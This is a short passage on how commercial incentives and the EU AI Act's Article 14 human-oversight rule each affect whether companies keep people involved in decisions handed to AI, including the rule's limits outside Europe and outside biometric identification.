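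The two remedies affect the handover of decisions to AI differently. If people and AI together are more accurate than AI alone, a company has a commercial reason to keep its people. Jain and colleagues warn that if AI alone consistently does better, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions. The fact-checking result gives companies a commercial reason to keep people on one task, but a competitor might decide that the improvement is not worth the human work.

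Article 14 can keep people involved even when that is unprofitable, because it applies to every company selling a covered system in the EU. It does not bind an army or a rival working entirely outside Europe. Outside biometric identification, it also does not require a person to approve each decision, so a company can automate decisions and have its staff monitor the system instead, as long as they can still oversee it effectively.
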